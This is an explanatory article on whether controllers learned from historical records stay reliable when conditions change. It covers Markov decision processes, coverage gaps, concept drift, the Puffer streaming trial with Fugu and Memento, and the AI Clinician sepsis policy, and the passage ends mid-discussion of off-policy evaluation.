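# Do controllers trained on historical data stay reliable when the environment changes?

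## Learning to act from past records, and how the world can depart from them

A controller is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and either chooses an action or makes predictions that directly drive someone else's actions. Examples include a simple thermostat and the software that sets the length of the green light at a junction. A hospital alarm that sends a nurse to a bedside also counts, because the nurse acts on its prediction. Engineers have long written the rules for controllers by hand. Now they often have a computer learn the rules from historical records, such as treatment histories, river levels, wind measurements, and logs of past decisions and their outcomes. Because conditions may have changed by the time the controller acts, its reliability depends on both what the records contain and what has happened since.

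A controller's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Usage varies a little between fields. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that spans machine learning and control engineering, treats "feedback controller" and "policy" as synonyms. The distinction is useful because an operator can replace the policy and leave the controller's sensors, motors and safety limits as they were.

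Designers compare policies using a reward, a number they assign to each action in each situation. It might measure money earned, closeness to a target temperature, or a patient's survival. The learning algorithm then searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

### The Markov decision process

Most of the mathematics of learned control rests on one model, the Markov decision process. Its parts are few:

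- **States** *s*: the situations the controller can meet, such as a reservoir's water level together with the season.
- **Actions** *a*: what the controller can do, such as opening the gates.
- **Transition probabilities** *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*): the chance that state *s′* comes next, given state *s* and action *a*.
- **Rewards** *r*(*s*, *a*): the score for taking action *a* in state *s*.
- **Discount factor** *γ*, at least 0 and below 1: how much a reward one step later counts against the same reward now.

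"Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that bears on the next decision.

A policy *π* gives the probability of each action in each state. Let it run and it produces a chain of states, actions and rewards. Its value is the average discounted total over all the chains that might result:

*J*(*π*) = E[ *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + … ]

With *γ* = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest *J*.

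The average in that formula depends on *P*, which has no time index. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that learn a policy from rewards, and the proofs that its standard algorithms reach the best values require bounded rewards and functions *P* and *r* that do not change over time. Padakandla (2020) states this condition explicitly in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, while other presentations leave it implicit. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same condition to classify processes, calling a process stationary if the joint distribution of next state and reward stays fixed and non-stationary otherwise. For a controller learned from records, this means that *P* and *r* must be the same during use as they were in the years when the data was gathered.

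The ordinary model also requires precise knowledge of the transition probabilities, *P*, which Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) call restrictive in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. A finite set of records never supplies such precise knowledge. A learned policy can therefore go wrong because its designers never knew *P* well enough, or because *P* has since changed.

### Three uses of history

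A developer can train a model to predict outcomes from records of past measurements and what followed them, such as vital signs and later diagnoses. The developer then attaches an action to the prediction, for example calling a nurse when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. Developers usually check such a model by holding back part of the data and measuring the model's error on it. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, explains that this check estimates the error only on data distributed like the data so far. Once the model is in use, the circumstances of measurement can change, and the practical consequences of its predictions may alter the data.

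Alternatively, the developer can learn the policy itself from logged decisions, which is called offline reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formulation. The learner receives a fixed collection of entries, each with a state, the action taken, the state that followed and the reward. The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever took those actions, such as the doctors or the old control software. Training involves no new trials, which makes the approach attractive in medicine, where it would be unacceptable to let a half-trained policy treat patients in order to learn from the results. But in their comparison of method families, Schoellig and colleagues say that model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without modelling the dynamics, has no intrinsic guarantee of stability or safety once the policy is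 running. They include learning from a fixed dataset in this family.

Alternatively, the developer can build a simulator from the records and train in it by trial and error, as often as computing time allows. The resulting policy is the best one for the simulator's version of *P*, including any errors in that version. Levine and colleagues attribute the popularity of simulators partly to the weakness of offline methods, since good ones would often make hand-designed simulators unnecessary. That seems to undervalue simulators a little. Opening a dam's gates does not alter the rain upstream, so inflow measurements and the reservoir's geometry are enough to calculate what any release rule would have done to the water level, even a rule nobody has tried. A patient's blood pressure records can't be reused this way, because the drug affects the next reading.

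### Missing records and a changing world

Researchers use "distribution shift" for any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. The term covers two problems with different remedies. Levine and colleagues mostly use "distributional shift" to mean that a new policy visits states the old one did not. Freiesleben and Grote use "natural distribution shifts" for changes such as new cameras, different lighting or different patients. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) explicitly separate the two problems in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

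The coverage gap consists of the situations and actions that appear rarely or never in the records. It exists even if the world doesn't change. For example, a log of ten years of driving to work by the motorway contains no information about the back road. Ni and colleagues formalise this as behavioural support, which is the set of actions that appear in the data for a given state with more than some small probability. For a state that never appears, the set is empty. Any policy meant to do better than the behaviour policy must sometimes act differently from it, and so must rely on predictions that the records may not be sufficient to verify.

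Small errors then accumulate. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues for an easy case, in which the records label every state with the best possible action and the learner only has to copy it. Suppose the copy errs with probability *ε* on states like those in the records, and the task lasts *H* steps. The best available bound on the number of mistakes is proportional to *H*²*ε*. At each of the *H* steps there is a chance *ε* of a slip, which can lead to a state unlike any in the records, where the policy may keep erring for up to *H* more steps. With *H* = 100 and *ε* = 0.01, there would be about *Hε* = 1 mistake if slips didn't lead to others, but *H*²*ε* is 100, a mistake at practically every step. This is a worst-case bound, and policies often do better in real tasks because many slips correct themselves. The bound falls to one proportional to *Hε*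 if the learner can run its own policy and someone labels the states it reaches, but offline learning doesn't allow this. Its usual defence is pessimism, which means assigning low values to actions that the records hardly support.

The other problem is non-stationarity, which means that the environment itself changes. Padakandla models it as a family of Markov decision processes with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities and rewards. The environment follows one member of the family until a changepoint, then switches to another. If there are no changepoints, this is an ordinary Markov decision process. At the other extreme, the dynamics change at every step. In her example of a traffic junction, the state is how full each lane is and the action is how long the light stays green. When a concert ends and more cars arrive, the same queue and the same green light lead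 to a longer queue than before. A fixed policy may then no longer be the best one, so the search has to include policies that depend on time and history, a space that Padakandla calls intractably large.

More data from before the environment changed narrows a coverage gap but does nothing to address the change, and it can do harm if it makes designers more confident in a *P* that no longer holds. Pessimism has a similar limit, because it keeps a policy close to what people did in the past, which is sensible while the past still applies. As Ni and colleagues note, actions that were optimal according to the records may stop being optimal after the dynamics, rewards or task change, and a policy that stays close to the records will keep taking them.

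Some cases fall between the two. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) mentions a model that learns from patients at a few hospitals and is then used at many. Nothing has changed over time, but the new hospitals may differ in equipment, treatment and mix of patients. Broader records would help if they included the ways the hospitals differ, which suggests treating this case as a coverage gap.

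### Kinds of change

Consider a street seller who decides each morning how many umbrellas to carry, going by the forecast and by last year's sales.

**Covariate shift** is a change in how often situations occur, while the same situation still leads to the same outcome. For example, this autumn has more rainy days than last year's, but each rainy day brings as many buyers as before. The seller's rule still works well if last year had enough rainy days to learn from. If it had only two, the seller now relies mostly on the part of the rule with the least evidence behind it, and the old coverage gap starts to cost money.

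**Concept drift** is a change in the outcome that follows from the same situation. For example, a competing shop opens across the road and sells umbrellas at half the price, so the same rain now brings in half as many buyers. Freiesleben and Grote give a medical example in which a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but much weaker signs by the end of 2022, after the virus had mutated. They call this "label shift", meaning a change in how common the predicted outcome is. But it is concept drift, because the same symptoms no longer indicated COVID-19 as strongly.

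**Changed goals** alter the reward but not the dynamics. The seller hurts her back and now wants to carry as little as possible. Her sales records are still accurate, and they remain useful if they list weather, stock and sales separately, because she can then rescore each past day under the new goal. A frozen policy, one that nobody updates after deployment, remains trained for the old goal.

**Change caused by the system's own actions** arises when people respond to what the controller does. Commuters come to rely on the seller being there on wet mornings and stop bringing umbrellas from home, so last year's figures understate the demand. When a prediction changes the thing it predicts, researchers call it performative prediction.

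These changes often occur together, but some are easier to detect early. A covariate shift is visible in the observations, so the seller can detect it by counting wet days. Concept drift becomes visible only once outcomes come in, so a controller whose outcomes are rare or take months will reveal it late.

### A dam with two choices

For example, at the start of each season a dam operator either holds water to sell power and irrigation later or releases it to leave room for a flood. The probability of a flood in a season is *p*.

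| | Season without a flood | Season with a flood | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | +10 | −90 | 10 − 100*p* |
| Release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column for "hold" is (1 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × (−90), which simplifies to 10 − 100*p*, so holding has a positive expected value when *p* is below 0.10.

Suppose the records show floods in 5 per cent of seasons. Any competent learning method will correctly choose "hold", which is worth +5 a season on average. If the climate then shifts so that *p* becomes 0.15, the same policy loses 5 a season on average. Over twenty seasons, the operator's expected result is a loss of 100 instead of the gain of 100 predicted from the records. The sensors still read correctly and the policy still gives the same answer, but the same season and action now end in a flood more often, which is concept drift as described above. The change is hard to notice because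 85 seasons in 100 still bring the usual +10.

A thousand more seasons of data from the old climate would not have helped, because they would only have confirmed the 5 per cent. The coverage gap is a different problem. If past operators of the same dam had always released water, the river gauge would still give a good estimate of *p*, but no entry would show what a flood does to a full reservoir. The −90 would then be a guess even if the climate never changed.

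### What "robust" has to mean

Whether "hold" is a robust policy depends on which values of *p* count and how much loss is acceptable. Freiesleben and Grote's general definition of robustness includes both choices. It relates a target, such as a model's performance in use, to a modifier, such as the conditions of use. The target is robust if it stays within a given tolerance over a limited domain of changes to the modifier. This tolerance limits change in either direction, but an operator does not mind a policy that earns more than expected, so a floor on the policy's value suits controllers better. A policy is robust over a stated set of environments, with a stated floor, if its value stays at or above the floor in every environment in the set.

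Once the range of *p* and the floor are stated, we can determine whether each policy for the dam is robust. For *p* from 0.03 to 0.08 and a floor of 0, "hold" is robust because its worst value is +2. If the range extends to 0.15, its worst value falls to −5, so it is no longer robust unless the floor is lowered too, for example to −10. "Release" meets a floor of 0 for every possible *p*, but it can still be a poor choice because it gives up 5 a season if the old climate persists.

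Calling a controller "robust" rules nothing out unless the claim specifies both a set of environments and a floor on the discounted total reward. Without the set, a supporter can consider only the environment in the records, while a critic can choose one bad enough to make any ambitious policy fail. Every controller passes if the floor is left unspecified, because some floor always holds, even if it is too low to be useful. If no single reward is below −*B*, the discounted total can never fall below −*B*/(1 − *γ*).

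It also matters what has to stay stable. One natural requirement is that whenever a model shows some trustworthy behaviour on an input, it also shows it on every input within a fixed distance. Hornischer proves that if a chain of such small steps connects any two inputs, only behaviour that is present everywhere or nowhere can meet this requirement, because the behaviour must carry over from each link to the next. Hornischer also considers weaker versions, including a probabilistic one that he finds promising. For a controller the lesson is fairly mild. A good dam policy that is given *p* has to switch from "hold" to "release" somewhere, and near *p* = 0.10 a tiny change in *p* flips the action. Both actions are worth 0 at that point, so the flip doesn't reduce performance. The requirement should therefore set a minimum level of performance and leave individual actions free to change.

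The uncertainty set is the stated collection of possible environments. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* specifies it as a pair of budgets.

In this 2026 paper, one budget limits how far the transition probabilities may lie from a nominal model, and the other does the same for the rewards. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction with the same title as the survey by Suilen and colleagues, describes the set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the dataset. It scores a policy by its worst return across them.

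The range of values that is "plausible given the dataset" may exclude the true value once the world changes. Two floods in 40 seasons are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with any *p* from about 0.01 to 0.17, which happens to include the future value of 0.15. Fifty floods in 1,000 seasons narrow the range to roughly 0.04 to 0.06, which excludes 0.15. A range built this way reflects only uncertainty about the old climate, so it shrinks as the records grow. To cover a new climate, someone has to widen it using information from outside the records, such as a climate model or an engineer's judgement.

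## Video streaming: a frozen model against one retrained every day

A video service cuts each programme into chunks and stores every chunk at several levels of compression, from small and blurred to large and sharp. Every few seconds it has to choose which version to send next, a decision called adaptive bitrate selection. The viewer's device holds a buffer of chunks that have arrived but not yet played. Playback uses up one second of video per second, while new chunks arrive as fast as the connection allows. If the buffer runs empty, the picture freezes until more video arrives, which engineers call a stall.

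Choosing which version of each video chunk to send is a Markov decision process. The state is the buffer level plus whatever the server knows about the connection, the action is the version to send, and the reward rises with picture quality and falls with stalling. The hard part is the transition probabilities, here the chances that a chunk of a given size takes one, two or ten seconds to arrive. They depend on the viewer's wifi, other people's traffic and equipment that network companies keep replacing. One would therefore expect a controller trained in one year to do worse a few years later.

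### The Puffer trial

Puffer is a public Stanford University website that streams six American television channels live for free. The site assigns each visit at random to one of several algorithms, and viewers don't know which one they have. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports an eight-month trial on the site in 2019, with 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of video. Each two-second chunk of video came in ten versions, and the buffer held at most 15 seconds of video.

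The trial compared five algorithms. Buffer-based control follows a simple rule that allows larger chunks when the buffer is fuller, without forecasting network conditions. Two classical planners, MPC-HM and its more cautious variant RobustMPC-HM, estimate the connection's speed from the last five chunks and plan a few chunks ahead. Pensieve is a neural network that chooses each chunk's version directly. It was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replays recorded network speeds. Fugu, the Stanford team's own design, combines a learned forecast with a classical planner.

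| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality | Change in quality between chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| Buffer-based control | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |

Picture quality here means SSIM, a measure of how closely the compressed picture resembles the original. Fugu had the best and steadiest picture. RobustMPC-HM stalled about as little as Fugu, but its picture was the worst of the five. The simple rule did surprisingly well, with a better picture than Pensieve and about as much stalling. Fugu's designers ran the trial, but this is less worrying because they randomised the visits and published the data.

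Viewers with Fugu also stayed 5 to 9 per cent longer on average. The whole gain came from sessions of more than three hours, and the team could not fully explain it. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, had reported a gain of 10 to 20 per cent. The estimate roughly halved after the team added more data and corrected errors in their analysis software.

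### Rare stalls and wide margins

Only 4 per cent of the streams in the trial stalled. Stalls totalled 7.9 days across the five algorithms, an average of about 38 hours each, according to the flow chart in Yan's doctoral thesis, *Practical Machine Learning for Sequential Decision Problems on the Internet* (2020). A single viewer who sat through an hour of stalling would therefore add 2 to 3 per cent to an algorithm's total. Viewing times are just as lopsided. Such data are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases make up much of the total, so averages take a lot of data to settle.

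Yan and colleagues estimated how much chance could have affected the results by repeatedly drawing simulated sets of streams from the real ones and recalculating the time stalled. Even with at least 2.5 years of video per algorithm, the 95 per cent margin on time stalled was between ±13 and ±21 per cent of the measured value. With one year per algorithm, they could not have distinguished a 20 per cent improvement from chance. Pensieve stalled for 0.17 per cent of the time and the simple rule for 0.19 per cent. That difference of about a tenth is smaller than the margins, so the trial does not establish that Pensieve stalls less.

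Earlier papers in this field had claimed improvements of 3 to 25 per cent, based on recorded traces or live tests that lasted hours or days. Yan plots the results of the 2019 trial after a day, a week, a month and eight months. The trial collected 17 days of video in its first day and 169 in its first month, and he warns that benefits reported on too little data can be pure noise. This is mainly a problem for small and medium-sized operators. YouTube, which the Stanford team understood to have more than 60 million streams at any moment, accumulates two years of viewing in about a second.

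### Why Pensieve's advantage disappeared

Pensieve had beaten both the simple rule and the classical planners in its designers' tests, which ran mostly in emulation and partly on real networks. Yan and colleagues built a similar emulator and replayed a public set of American broadband measurements in it. Pensieve again stalled the least, but its advantage disappeared on Puffer.

Part of the reason is that the recorded traces list only how fast a connection was at each moment. On a real connection, the delay also varies, other traffic competes for capacity, and the speed depends on the size of the video chunk. The emulator used a fixed delay of 40 milliseconds and didn't model competing traffic or the effect of chunk size. The broadband traces also had a markedly different spread of speeds from the connections of Puffer's viewers.

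The comparison was also a little unfair to Pensieve. It maximises bitrate, the number of bits sent per second, as a stand-in for picture quality, whereas the other four algorithms received the measured quality of each version of the video. By its own measure it did well, with the second-highest bitrate in the trial. Its designers had also done most of their testing with a single video, while Puffer needed a model that could handle many. The Stanford team asked them for advice, trained six models and deployed the best, but could not change what Pensieve maximises.

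In January 2020 the team tried to improve Pensieve by training it on speeds recorded from real Puffer sessions. It improved, but it remained significantly worse than both Fugu and the simple rule, so more representative records were not enough. Fugu's design needed data from real use to work at all. When the team trained a copy of Fugu in the emulator and tested it on real viewers, its performance was, in their word, "horrible", worse than that of every other algorithm.

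The emulator's transition probabilities were wrong from the first day, so both failures would have happened even if the Internet had not changed.

### How Fugu divides the work

Fugu learns only one thing, which is how long a chunk will take to arrive. For every chunk it goes through the same steps:

1. The server collects the sizes and arrival times of the last eight chunks, together with statistics that its networking software keeps anyway, such as the round-trip time of data packets.
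2. For each available version of the next chunk, a small neural network predicts the transmission time. It gives a probability for each of 21 intervals, from under a quarter of a second to over 9.75 seconds.
3. A classical planner scores the possible choices over the next five chunks, about ten seconds of video, and finds the plan with the highest expected total.
4. The server sends the first chunk of that plan, measures how long it took, and starts again.

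The score of a single chunk is

*Q* − *λ*|*Q* − *Q*₀| − *μ* · max(*T* − *B*, 0)

where *Q* is the chunk's picture quality, *Q*₀ the quality of the chunk before it, *T* the transmission time and *B* the seconds of video in the buffer. The last term is the length of the stall. The team set *λ* to 1 and *μ* to 100, so one second of stalling costs as much as 100 decibels of picture quality.

The network predicts probabilities instead of a single time because a small chance of a long delay can change which version of a chunk is better to send. Suppose the buffer holds three seconds of video and the last chunk had a quality of 17. The next chunk has a sharp version with a quality of 17 and a blurred one with a quality of 15. The sharp version will probably take one second to arrive, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it takes four, which would stall the video for one second. Assume the blurred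 version is sure to arrive in time. It scores 15 − 2 = 13, where the 2 is the penalty for the drop in quality. A planner that uses only the most likely time scores the sharp version at 17 and sends it. With the full probabilities and a penalty of 100 per second of stalling, the sharp version scores 17 − 0.05 × 100 × 1 = 12, so the planner sends the blurred one.

In deployment, a version of Fugu that made single-value predictions stalled five times as much as the normal version. That test had only 39 days of video, so the exact factor is unreliable, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. A version that used a linear formula instead of the neural network stalled 2.5 times as much as the normal version over 448 days of video.

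### Predictions that someone can check

Each of Fugu's predictions can be checked within seconds, when the chunk arrives. Every chunk therefore becomes a labelled training example, even if another algorithm chose it. As a result, Fugu's training data includes many choices that Fugu would not have made, which narrows the coverage gap.

A learned decision gets no such label, because judging whether a smaller chunk would have been better requires knowing what would have happened afterwards. The clearest sign of a bad choice is a stall, which occurs in about one stream in 25. Reinforcement learning by trial and error works by varying an action slightly and checking whether the reward changes. But the team calculated that telling apart two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15 per cent takes about two years of video. Yan suspected in 2020 that such training directly on the Internet was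 not yet feasible. He describes Fugu as model-based offline reinforcement learning, because it learns the environment's behaviour from logs and leaves the decision to a planner.

A predictor is also likely to degrade more slowly than a learned decision rule. Fugu's network receives the last eight arrival times as input, so its input changes when a connection slows down in the evening, and its training data probably included slow connections. A change that might have been concept drift for a cruder model is therefore a covariate shift for Fugu. The planner also makes a new plan from the true buffer level at every step, so one bad prediction does not commit it to a bad plan.

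A decision rule like Pensieve's also depends on much more of its training environment than a predictor like Fugu's does. Its weights reflect the reward, the chunk sizes and the simulated network conditions, and a change in any of them can make it out of date. If Fugu's operator decided that stalls matter twice as much, they could double *μ* without retraining the predictor. This argument rests only on the designs of the two systems, because the comparisons of old and new models on Puffer that follow cover only Fugu's predictor and don't show how fast Pensieve would have become outdated under the same conditions.

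### Frozen against daily

The Stanford team was not confident that Fugu's predictor would stay accurate, so they retrained it every day on a sample from the previous two weeks, with more weight on recent days. Each retraining took about six hours on a 48-core server. From August 2019 to the start of January 2020, apart from a break of several weeks, they compared the daily version with copies frozen in February, March, April and May 2019. Across 490,596 streams, they found no benefit from daily retraining and concluded that it "appears to be overkill". They added that a viewer from an unfamiliar network might one day make Fugu's performance collapse before anyone could retrain it.

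*On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) analysed almost 900 days of the comparison, up to October 2022, when Puffer discontinued the version retrained daily. By then the model frozen in February 2019 was more than three and a half years old. Daily retraining had improved picture quality by 0.17 per cent and cut the time stalled by 4.17 per cent on average, but the effect on stalling varied widely. In some months the retrained model spent half as much time stalled as the frozen one, and in others twice as much.

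A 4 per cent difference is too small to be reliable evidence on its own. The 2019 trial had a margin of error of about ±15 per cent with 2.6 years of video per algorithm. If the margin shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, narrowing it to ±4 per cent would take about 37 years of video per algorithm. Daily retraining may have helped slightly or not at all, but a large average benefit would probably have been visible.

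The small gap between the two models shows only that this way of retraining recovered little of whatever the frozen model had lost. It doesn't show that the Internet hardly changed, because both models ran in the same conditions, and the gap would also have stayed small if those conditions had become harder for both. Yan and colleagues had suggested that Puffer's viewers might change little, or that two weeks of data might already be enough for the predictor.

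Dietmüller and colleagues blame the random samples. Most streams run smoothly, so a million random samples contain huge numbers of near-duplicates and few of the unusual situations that lead to stalls. Chance determines which of those situations are included, so the model's handling of them varies. Doubling the sample to two million made almost no difference. Some of the monthly swings must be ordinary noise, because stalls are rare. But on 20 per cent of days, the retrained model's predictions were also worse than the frozen model's in the hardest cases.

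### Memento: choosing what to keep

Dietmüller and colleagues built Memento in response. It changes what the predictor trains on and when, but leaves the predictor and Fugu's planner as they are. Memento's memory holds a million samples, as many as Fugu used. Every day it adds the new samples, then discards enough to stay within that limit.

It first sorts similar samples into batches of 256. For each pair of batches it calculates a distance *d* between 0 and 1, which measures how much their distributions differ. It does this once for the model's predictions and once for the transmission times that actually followed. A batch's density is then, apart from a constant, the average over all batches of

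exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²), with *h* = 0.1.

A batch at distance 0.1 contributes 0.61 to this average, and one at distance 0.3 only 0.01, so a batch's density reflects how many other batches are close to it. Memento uses the lower of a batch's two densities, so a batch counts as rare if either its predictions or its outcomes are unusual. It then discards batches at random, with dense ones much more likely to be discarded, and updates the densities as it goes.

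Memento uses the same quantities to decide when to retrain. It compares the current memory with the one it last trained on and estimates what share of the space now covered is new. It retrains only when that share reaches 10 per cent.

Memento ran on Puffer for 292 days from October 2022, with about 10.8 years of video. It retrained four times in the first eight days and three times in the following nine months. Viewers spent 0.20 per cent of their time stalled with Memento and 0.24 per cent with the model from February 2019, a reduction of 14 per cent when calculated from the unrounded figures. Picture quality was 0.14 per cent lower with Memento. Applying the 2019 trial's margins of error to this amount of data gives roughly ±10 per cent for the difference between two algorithms, so the reduction is probably real, but it is not far outside that margin.

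How Memento compares with daily retraining is less certain. Puffer retired the daily version 17 days into the deployment, leaving only the frozen model for live comparison. The claim that Memento's improvement is 3.5 times as large as daily retraining's therefore compares results from different periods. The team also replayed three six-month stretches of older Puffer data, and training on Memento's samples consistently gave better predictions for rare cases than training on random ones. A replay cannot measure stalls, however, because the recorded viewers do not respond to the new choices.

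Keeping rare samples can fill the memory with noise, because random noise also looks rare. The team ran a second variant that always discarded the densest batch of samples and so kept every unusual one. It retrained 14 times, and its picture quality was 4.4 per cent worse than the frozen model's. In the replays, the team also tried a committee of models, which keeps the samples on which the models' predictions differ most. It did better than Memento at first but ended with less than a third of Memento's improvement, probably because its memory had filled with noise. Some randomness in choosing which samples to discard seems to be necessary.

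### If the network changed faster

Puffer's conditions make it easier for an old model to keep working. All its streams come from one server at Stanford and go to viewers in the United States. The buffer gives the planner up to 15 seconds to recover from a bad prediction. Outcomes are quick and plentiful, and a connection's recent speed is a good predictor of its speed over the next few seconds. A frozen model that works for years under these conditions is therefore weak evidence that a model would stay reliable if its inputs didn't capture what changes.

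Dietmüller and colleagues tested harsher changes in a simulated data-centre network. In one experiment, the model had to distinguish three kinds of traffic that appeared one after another. Some retraining was unavoidable, because a frozen model could not have recognised traffic that first appeared after its training. A memory that kept random samples was slow to include the new traffic, while one that kept only the newest samples lost the earlier kinds entirely. In another experiment, the load on the network rose from 66 to 133 per cent of its capacity. Keeping only the newest samples worked well until the network was full, then gave unstable results. Memento's largest errors were generally smaller than those of the other methods.

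Memento naturally handles covariate shift, where the inputs change. If viewers begin to watch over satellite links, it keeps their samples because it has none like them. Concept drift, where the same inputs lead to different outcomes, is harder. If a new congestion control method comes into use, for instance, the old samples become wrong, and Memento is slowest to discard the rare ones. Keeping rare samples is sensible while rare patterns come back, as some did on Puffer. But in a network whose behavior kept changing, Memento would preserve misleading examples of the situations that cause stalls.

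A good planner can also hide worsening predictions for a while. In an earlier deployment, the variant of Memento that never forgets produced steadily worse predictions. The planner made up for them at first, but picture quality eventually fell by more than 30 per cent. The team later found a fault that had disabled part of the method, so this deployment is a poor test of that variant. Even so, an operator who monitored only picture quality and stalls would have noticed the problem late, although the prediction errors were available within seconds of every chunk.

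## A treatment policy for sepsis learned from hospital records

The Puffer team could assign visits to algorithms at random and check each prediction within seconds, but doctors who want a better policy for treating sepsis can't do either so easily. Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Besides treating the infection, doctors give intravenous fluids to increase blood volume and vasopressors to raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much fluid can harm the organs, and specialists still disagree about how to balance the two treatments. Doctors may wait weeks to learn whether a patient survives, and even then it is unclear which of the many doses affected the outcome.

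In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to learn better doses of fluid and vasopressor from hospital records alone. Their system, the AI Clinician, suggests a dose of each for every four-hour period.

### From patient charts to a policy

The records came from two American databases. MIMIC-III is open to researchers and covers one Boston teaching hospital, while eRI belongs to Philips and pools data from intensive care units across the country.

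| | MIMIC-III | eRI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training and choosing a model | Final test |
| Period of the database | 2001–2012 | 2003–2016 |
| Intensive care units included | 5 | 128 |
| Admissions with sepsis included | 17,083 | 79,073 |
| Patients who received vasopressors | 35% | 30% |
| Deaths in hospital | 11.3% | 16.4% |

The team represented up to 72 hours of each stay as a series of four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values, and each group became a state. Two more states represent discharge and death. The 25 possible actions are the combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. For each treatment, one level is no dose and the other four are the quartiles of the doses that doctors had given.

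The transition probabilities came from counting how often patients in a given state who received a given action moved to each of the other states. The reward was +100 if a patient survived and −100 if they died, with no intermediate rewards. The discount factor was 0.99. In the Boston data, survival meant being alive after 90 days. The eRI database lacked that information, so survival there meant leaving hospital alive.

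An algorithm called policy iteration then found the best policy for this model. It starts with a random policy, calculates the value of every state under it, switches each state to the action with the highest expected value, and repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

The database is large but provides few observations for estimating each transition probability in the model. The 13,666 admissions used for training, at about 14 steps each, provide some 190,000 steps. If these were spread evenly over the 18,750 combinations of state and action, each combination would have about ten steps for estimating the chances of moving to any of 752 states. The team therefore excluded transitions seen fewer than five times and let the policy choose only among actions that doctors had taken fairly often.

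The learned policy, called the AI Clinician, recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Patients in eRI received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the AI Clinician would have raised this to 30 per cent. On a scale from −100 to +100, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. The paper claims that the value of the AI Clinician's treatment is "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians. It also reports that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the suggested ones.

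### Estimating the value of an untried policy

No patient had received treatment from the AI Clinician, so the figure of 84.5 is an off-policy evaluation, an estimate of a policy's value from records that another policy produced. The usual method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been likely to produce. Let *π* be the new policy and *β* the behaviour policy, here the doctors'. A record with states *s*ₜ and actions *a*ₜ receives the weight

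*w* = ∏ₜ *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / *β*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

and the estimated value is the weighted average of the outcomes *R* over all *N* records:

*V*(*π*) = (1/*N*) Σ *wR*

Suppose 100 patients are in the same state. Doctors give 20 of them a vasopressor, and 15 of those 20 survive. A policy that always gives the drug matches those 20 records, so each gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the other 80 get a weight of 0. The policy's estimated survival rate is therefore 15 × 5 / 100, or 75 per cent.

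The method doesn't require the transition probabilities. The probability of a whole record is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. When we divide the record's probability under *π* by its probability under *β*, the transition probabilities cancel, but only if they are the same under both policies. If the hospital has changed since it collected the records, each step needs another factor, the new transition probability divided by the old one, which we can't estimate from the old records.

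The state must also include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that no statistical test can confirm that it does. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, so if the state omits part of their illness, the treatment can appear to cause the deaths.

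### Few matching records

Even if these assumptions hold, importance sampling has few usable records for long treatments. Suppose the new policy always picks one action per state and doctors chose that action half the time. After ten steps, only 1 record in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) still matches the policy. That record receives a weight of 1,024, and all the others receive zero. After 14 steps the share is 1 in 16,384, so all the Boston admissions would supply about one matching record.

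The effective sample size expresses how many equally weighted records would be about as informative as the weighted ones. A common formula is

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

A hundred records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one record has a weight of 50 and the other 99 have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 8.5. Gottesman and colleagues use a simpler and more generous measure, the number of records with nonzero weight. In a test set of 3,855 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, their learned policy had an average of 25 such records. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state had only 167.

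Patients whose treatment matched the learned policy also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps against 13 for the whole group. This makes sense, because a short stay gives doctors fewer chances to depart from the policy.

Researchers have several ways to reduce the resulting noise. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*, which keeps the estimate within the range of real outcomes but introduces bias. For example, if one surviving patient carries all the weight, the estimated survival is 100 per cent. Doubly robust methods start with a model's prediction and use the weighted records to correct it, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that they still depend on the effective sample size. Gottesman and colleagues also found that some of their model's overestimate carried over into such an estimate. The model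 had valued the policy at about 70, which by their calculation would require no deaths and stays less than half as long.

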